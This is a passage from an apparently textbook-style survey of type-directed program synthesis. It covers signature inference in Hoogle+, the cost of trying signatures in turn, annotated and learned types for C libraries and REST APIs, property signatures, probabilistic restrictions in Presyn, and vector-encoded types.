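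The signature list of integers → list of integers keeps the target program in the search space, but it also keeps every program that sorts the elements or does arithmetic on them.

### Inferring a signature from examples

James and colleagues built Hoogle+, a web tool that uses the H+ search over Haskell libraries. If the user gives only examples, Hoogle+ suggests signatures as follows:

1. It finds the type of each example and then the least general type that covers them all. The pairs [1, 1, 1] → [1] and "abaa" → "aba" give list of a → list of a, and Hoogle+ adds an equality test because integers and characters both have one.
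2. It considers every type more general than this one.
3. It deletes types that only useless programs have, such as list of integers → list of a, and types with an input the program could not use.
4. It ranks the rest and shows up to ten. The ranking favours types that keep structures such as lists intact, then types with few distinct parts, then more general types.

When the right signature had four type variables and Hoogle+ was given one random example, between 3 million and 81 million types fitted the example. At least 168,000 remained after the third step, and the right one typically did not reach the top ten. With two examples, the right signature's median rank was 1. Examples therefore help to identify the signature as well as the program.

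James and colleagues also tested the tool with 30 programmers. In 76 queries with examples, the right signature ranked first 39 times and outside the top ten only 5 times. Participants relied on types alone in only 22 of 115 searches. They completed 44 of 60 tasks with Hoogle+, compared with 29 of 60 using an ordinary search engine for Haskell functions and an interpreter. Everyone used the ordinary tools first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

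Removing adjacent duplicates was the only task on which Hoogle+ made almost no difference to the completion rate. James and colleagues attribute this to how hard it was to work out that the type needs an equality test. Only one participant, a beginner, finished a task with a wrong program. They had picked a signature that was too wide, then accepted a program that seemed to fit the description but crashed on inputs they had not tried.

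### Trying signatures in turn

A synthesizer that is unsure of the signature can search with one, and move to the next if nothing fits. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the costs of searching everything that each signature allows, up to some program size. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that each signature is the first in the order to allow the target. The synthesizer always pays c₁, but pays c₂ only if the first search fails, and so on. If we charge the full cost even for the search that succeeds, the expected cost is

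c₁ + (1 − p₁)·c₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)·c₃ + …

If all searches take the same amount of compute and no target fits two of the signatures, trying the signatures from most to least probable uses the least compute on average. Any other order raises the chance of needing another search.

For the duplicates task, suppose the costs and probabilities are as follows.

| Signature | Search time | Probability that it is the narrowest one allowing the target |
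|---|---|---|
| list of a → list of a | 1 second | 50% |
| The same, with an equality test | 10 seconds | 30% |
| list of integers → list of integers | 100 seconds | 20% |

In this order, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 26 seconds. Starting with the widest signature, which allows everything the other two allow, takes 100 seconds. Trying all three takes at most 111 seconds.

Ordering signatures by probability alone can be slow when their search times differ. If the probabilities were 30%, 20% and 50%, a synthesizer that began with the most probable signature would take 100 seconds, while one that followed the order in the table would take 1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 58 seconds on average. Trying a narrow signature before a wider one that contains it takes an average of c₁ + (1 − p₁)·c₂ instead of c₂, which saves time whenever p₁ is greater than c₁/c₂. For example, running a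 one-second search before a 100-second search saves time on average if the first search succeeds more than 1% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the examples rule out every wrong program. With only the example [1, 1, 1] → [1], the one-second search would stop at "keep only the first element" and never reach the right signature. Starting with narrow signatures saves time, but it can make a wrong answer more likely if the user gives too few examples.

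### C library functions

Sometimes even the correct signature is too permissive to be useful. In *Augmenting Type Signatures for Program Synthesis*, Collie and O'Boyle (2019) wanted to reproduce functions from numerical libraries written in C without seeing their source code. A compiler could then recognize the same computation in a user's program and replace it with a call to a faster library. The synthesizer can generate unlimited examples by running the library function on any input. Yet Collie and O'Boyle call the problem intractable with only these examples and the signature.

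C's types leave out most of what determines the program's structure. A pointer to a number may point to a single value or the start of an array. The type doesn't give the array's length or show whether the function reads from the array or writes to it.

Their worked example is GEMV, which computes y ← αAx + βy for a matrix A, vectors x and y, and numbers α and β. They add three facts to its signature: x has n elements, y has m elements, and y is an output. The synthesizer has general rules that turn such facts into pieces of code:

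- An array of known size suggests a loop over its elements, which gives one loop for x and one for y.
- An output array suggests an instruction that writes to it.
- An array with no stated size, here the matrix, suggests reading from a position computed from the loop counters.

The synthesizer then tries different ways of combining the pieces. One puts the loop over x inside the loop over y and writes an element of y after each inner loop. With that structure, the synthesizer only has to find the right arithmetic.

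*Type-Directed Program Synthesis and Constraint Generation for Library Portability* (Collie, Ginsbach and O'Boyle, 2019) uses five kinds of annotation: sizes, outputs, parameters with a fixed set of allowed values, arrays that store several numbers per entry, and arrays whose elements are positions in another array. The researchers found most of this information in the libraries' documentation. The synthesizer reproduced each function in under four hours on a desktop computer, and they checked the results by comparing outputs on a large set of random inputs. Examples were unlimited, so the annotations helped by reducing the search rather than by making up for a lack of examples.

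### Learning finer types from recorded data

Web services have a similar problem. In Slack's API, channel names, user IDs and email addresses are all strings. A programmer who wants the email addresses of everyone in a named channel would have to ask for a program of type string → list of strings, a type that rules out few programs. Examples are also hard to supply, because the programmer can't see the service's internal data and running a wrong candidate could delete an account or send a message.

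Guo, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Type-Directed Program Synthesis for RESTful APIs*, describe APIphany, which learns finer types from recorded calls to a service. It first gives every text field its own type, then merges two types whenever the same value appears in both fields. For example, one code appears as the input of a call that looks up users, as the ID of a user, and as the creator of a channel, so all three fields get the type "user ID". The programmer can then ask for a program with the signature channel name → list of emails. These finer types are similar to Morel and colleagues' idea of a separate type for postcodes.

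With these types, APIphany solved 29 of 32 tasks on three services within 150 seconds each, compared with 4 without them. More than 1,000 programs still fit the type channel name → list of emails, including one that returns the address of the channel's creator. APIphany ranks the candidates by simulating them on the recorded calls, and it moves this program down because the program never returns more than one address. The simulation raised the number of tasks with the right program in the top ten from 12 to 23.

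APIphany can learn a type that is too wide or too narrow, and a type that is too narrow does more harm. If two unrelated fields happen to share a value, APIphany merges their types into one that is too wide. Guo and colleagues found one such case, in which channel names and message names had the same type. This can slow the search and let in some nonsensical programs, but it does not exclude the right one. To avoid accidental merges, APIphany ignores truth values and integers up to 1,000, which often coincide by chance. If the recorded calls never use a field, its type matches nothing else and is too narrow, so a program that needs to pass data to that field is ill-typed. This happened to about half of the optional inputs they examined, though programmers seldom need these inputs.

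### Property signatures

A learner can also use facts about the examples without turning those facts into types. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Property Signatures*, Odena and Sutton (2020) define a property as a small program that takes an input and its output and returns true or false. One property might check whether the input and output lists have the same length, and another whether every element of the input also occurs in the output. Over a set of examples, each property is always true, always false or mixed, and the list of these values for all properties is the property signature.

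Suppose the target program joins a list to its own reverse, so that [1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 2, 1]. On examples with non-empty lists, "every input element occurs in the output" and "the output contains duplicates" are always true, and "the lengths are equal" is always false. A learner can infer from these facts that the program should keep the input elements, copy them and make the list longer. The type list of a → list of a doesn't imply any of the three facts.

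These values are estimates, because the examples cover only some inputs. For the empty list, the lengths are equal, so the true value of that property is "mixed". Removing adjacent duplicates leaves [1, 2] unchanged, but the pair [1, 1, 1] → [1] suggests that the operation always shortens a list. A synthesizer that treated either estimate as a strict requirement would exclude the target.

Odena and Sutton therefore use property signatures to guide the search. They generate random properties, discard those that don't distinguish between training programs, and keep only the shortest of those that give the same values. A neural network takes the values of the remaining properties, which can number in the thousands, and predicts how often each of 86 library functions will appear in the target. The synthesizer fills typed holes much as λ² does, but each run uses only a small random selection of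 the library, weighted by the network's predictions. A function left out of one run can still be included in another.

Odena and Sutton tested this on 185 programs written by people, with about 28 hours of distributed search in each of three trials. The synthesizer solved 73 programs on average with property signatures and 28 when it selected functions by their frequency in the training data. Both versions inferred types from the examples and built only well-typed programs, so property signatures improved the search beyond whatever types contributed. A task counted as solved when the synthesizer found a program that fitted the examples, and they leave aside which fitting program is the intended one.

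On 32 simpler tasks, Odena and Sutton also compared property signatures with the method of DeepCoder, an earlier system whose network reads the example values directly. Property signatures solved 16.3 tasks on average, the DeepCoder method 3.3, and random selection 3.0. They attribute this to differences between the test and training examples. A network trained on particular numbers may do badly on unfamiliar ones, but a property such as whether the output is longer than the input does not depend on the numbers.

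Properties may also help a synthesizer find helper functions. If a partial program has the form f(g(x)) with g unknown, the type of g follows from the type of f and the signature of the whole program. Its property signature does not follow so directly, so Odena and Sutton trained a network to predict it. On 5,000 test pairs of random list functions, the network was 87.5% accurate, which they describe as substantially better than chance. In one case, f's output contained only elements of its input, but the whole program's output sometimes contained other elements. The network correctly predicted that g's output sometimes contained elements that were not in its input. They did not build this network into the synthesizer, so its effect on search is unknown.

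### Excluding programs or making them less likely

Collie, Woodruff and O'Boyle (2020), in *Modeling Black-Box Components with Probabilistic Synthesis*, returned to the C libraries and replaced the hand-written annotations with learned predictions. Their synthesizer, Presyn, first predicts from the signature which pieces of code the target contains, such as a loop over two arrays. It also uses the observed behaviour, since an array that changes during a run must be an output. Predicting too many pieces only slows the search, but if Presyn misses one and searches only among the pieces it did predict, it can't build the target.

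Presyn avoids this by mixing two probability distributions. It learns from earlier programs how often each piece follows each other piece. One distribution, P′, sets the probability of every piece outside the predicted set to zero, while the other, P, does not. Presyn draws the next piece from

b·P′ + (1 − b)·P

where b is between 0 and 1. With b = 1, the prediction is a strict constraint. With any smaller value, Presyn can still choose a piece that the prediction missed, provided that the training programs used it in that position.

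This safeguard adds little work. Suppose a random draw from a restricted set of programs has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the target, and a draw from the full set has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to hit the target.

| Where the learner draws from | If the restriction is right | If it excludes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted set only | 100 | Never succeeds |
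| Each set half the time | About 200 | 20,000 |
| Full set only | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Drawing from both sets gives the target at least half the probability it has under the better set alone, a loss of at most one bit in the terms used earlier for priors. If the restriction is right 95% of the time, drawing from both takes about 1,200 attempts on average.

Without annotations, Presyn reproduced 10 of the 11 functions from the earlier study. The exception was multiplication by a sparse matrix (one with mostly zero entries), for which the earlier synthesizer had needed extensive help. Collie and colleagues also reproduced 12 more functions from the same libraries.

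Strict exclusion still makes sense for programs that are certain to fail, such as tail(length(x)), because a learner gains nothing by keeping them. A softer preference is easiest to justify when the signature is a guess or the type checker is incomplete, as with the TypeScript decoder that blocked calls to isPalindrome.

### Do people infer the type first?

Asked what they want for lunch, people name a food and never a time of day. Sosa and Ullman propose that human reasoning has two stages. A person first infers a type signature for the answer, and then searches for a good answer of that type. They reinterpret several earlier findings as support:

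- In an experiment by Garcia and Koelling (1966), rats drank water that was either sweet or accompanied by light and noise. Rats that then became nauseous from radiation avoided the sweet water, and rats that received electric shocks avoided the bright, noisy water. Sosa and Ullman suggest that the animals consider only causes of the right type for each effect.
- Chu and Schulz (2021) asked adults and children aged four to eight to judge possible answers to a question. Both groups rated statements that could not answer the question as equally bad, even if the statements were true.
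- Ullman and co-workers (2016) asked adults to invent names for things such as pubs. The answers followed templates like "The [adjective] [noun]", which suggests that people don't consider arbitrary sentences and then reject them.
- Shtulman and Carey (2007) found that adults and children distinguish impossible events, such as eating lightning for dinner, from merely improbable ones, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Young children called more of the improbable events impossible.

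A natural objection is that a system of soft preferences could explain the same behaviour by giving impossible events a probability at or near zero. Sosa and Ullman reply that some ideas, such as a square circle, are malformed rather than unlikely, like a program that does not type-check. The findings do not settle this, because rats that strongly prefer one kind of cause would behave much like rats that can't consider any other, and none of the experiments was designed to detect types. The results with young children also suggest that people learn part of the boundary between improbable and impossible.

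Sosa and Ullman call the proposal speculative and say that it needs experiments and a formal theory. They suggest starting with a type theory for one area, such as people's intuitive understanding of physics, and testing whether people use those types when they reason about that area.

### Types as vectors

A neural network can more easily guess a signature before the search if similar types have similar representations. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!*, Tomkins-Flanagan, Hanley and Kelly (2025) designed a programming language called Doug in which each type is a vector, a long list of numbers. They hope a learner could guess a program's type, search among programs of that type, and revise the guess if the search fails.

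Doug describes a type by filling named slots. A list type has three: its kind, the type of its elements, and a level that limits how deeply the program can nest recursive computations. Doug makes one vector for each combination of filled slots and adds the vectors together. Three slots have seven non-empty combinations, so two list types that differ only in their elements share at least three combinations and lie fairly close together. If Doug used only the combination of all three slots, the two types could look unrelated. With this arrangement, a small adjustment to the network during training usually changes the guessed type only slightly.

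The types also exclude slow programs. Each recursive step uses up a credit, and the number of credits depends on the size of the input, so every well-typed program runs in time polynomial in that size. A synthesizer would never have to test a candidate that runs forever or takes exponential time.

Tomkins-Flanagan and colleagues present the encoding but do not train a network on it. They leave open whether any type system can narrow the search enough for synthesis to run in polynomial time, and whether learning to guess the types would take long enough to cancel the benefit.
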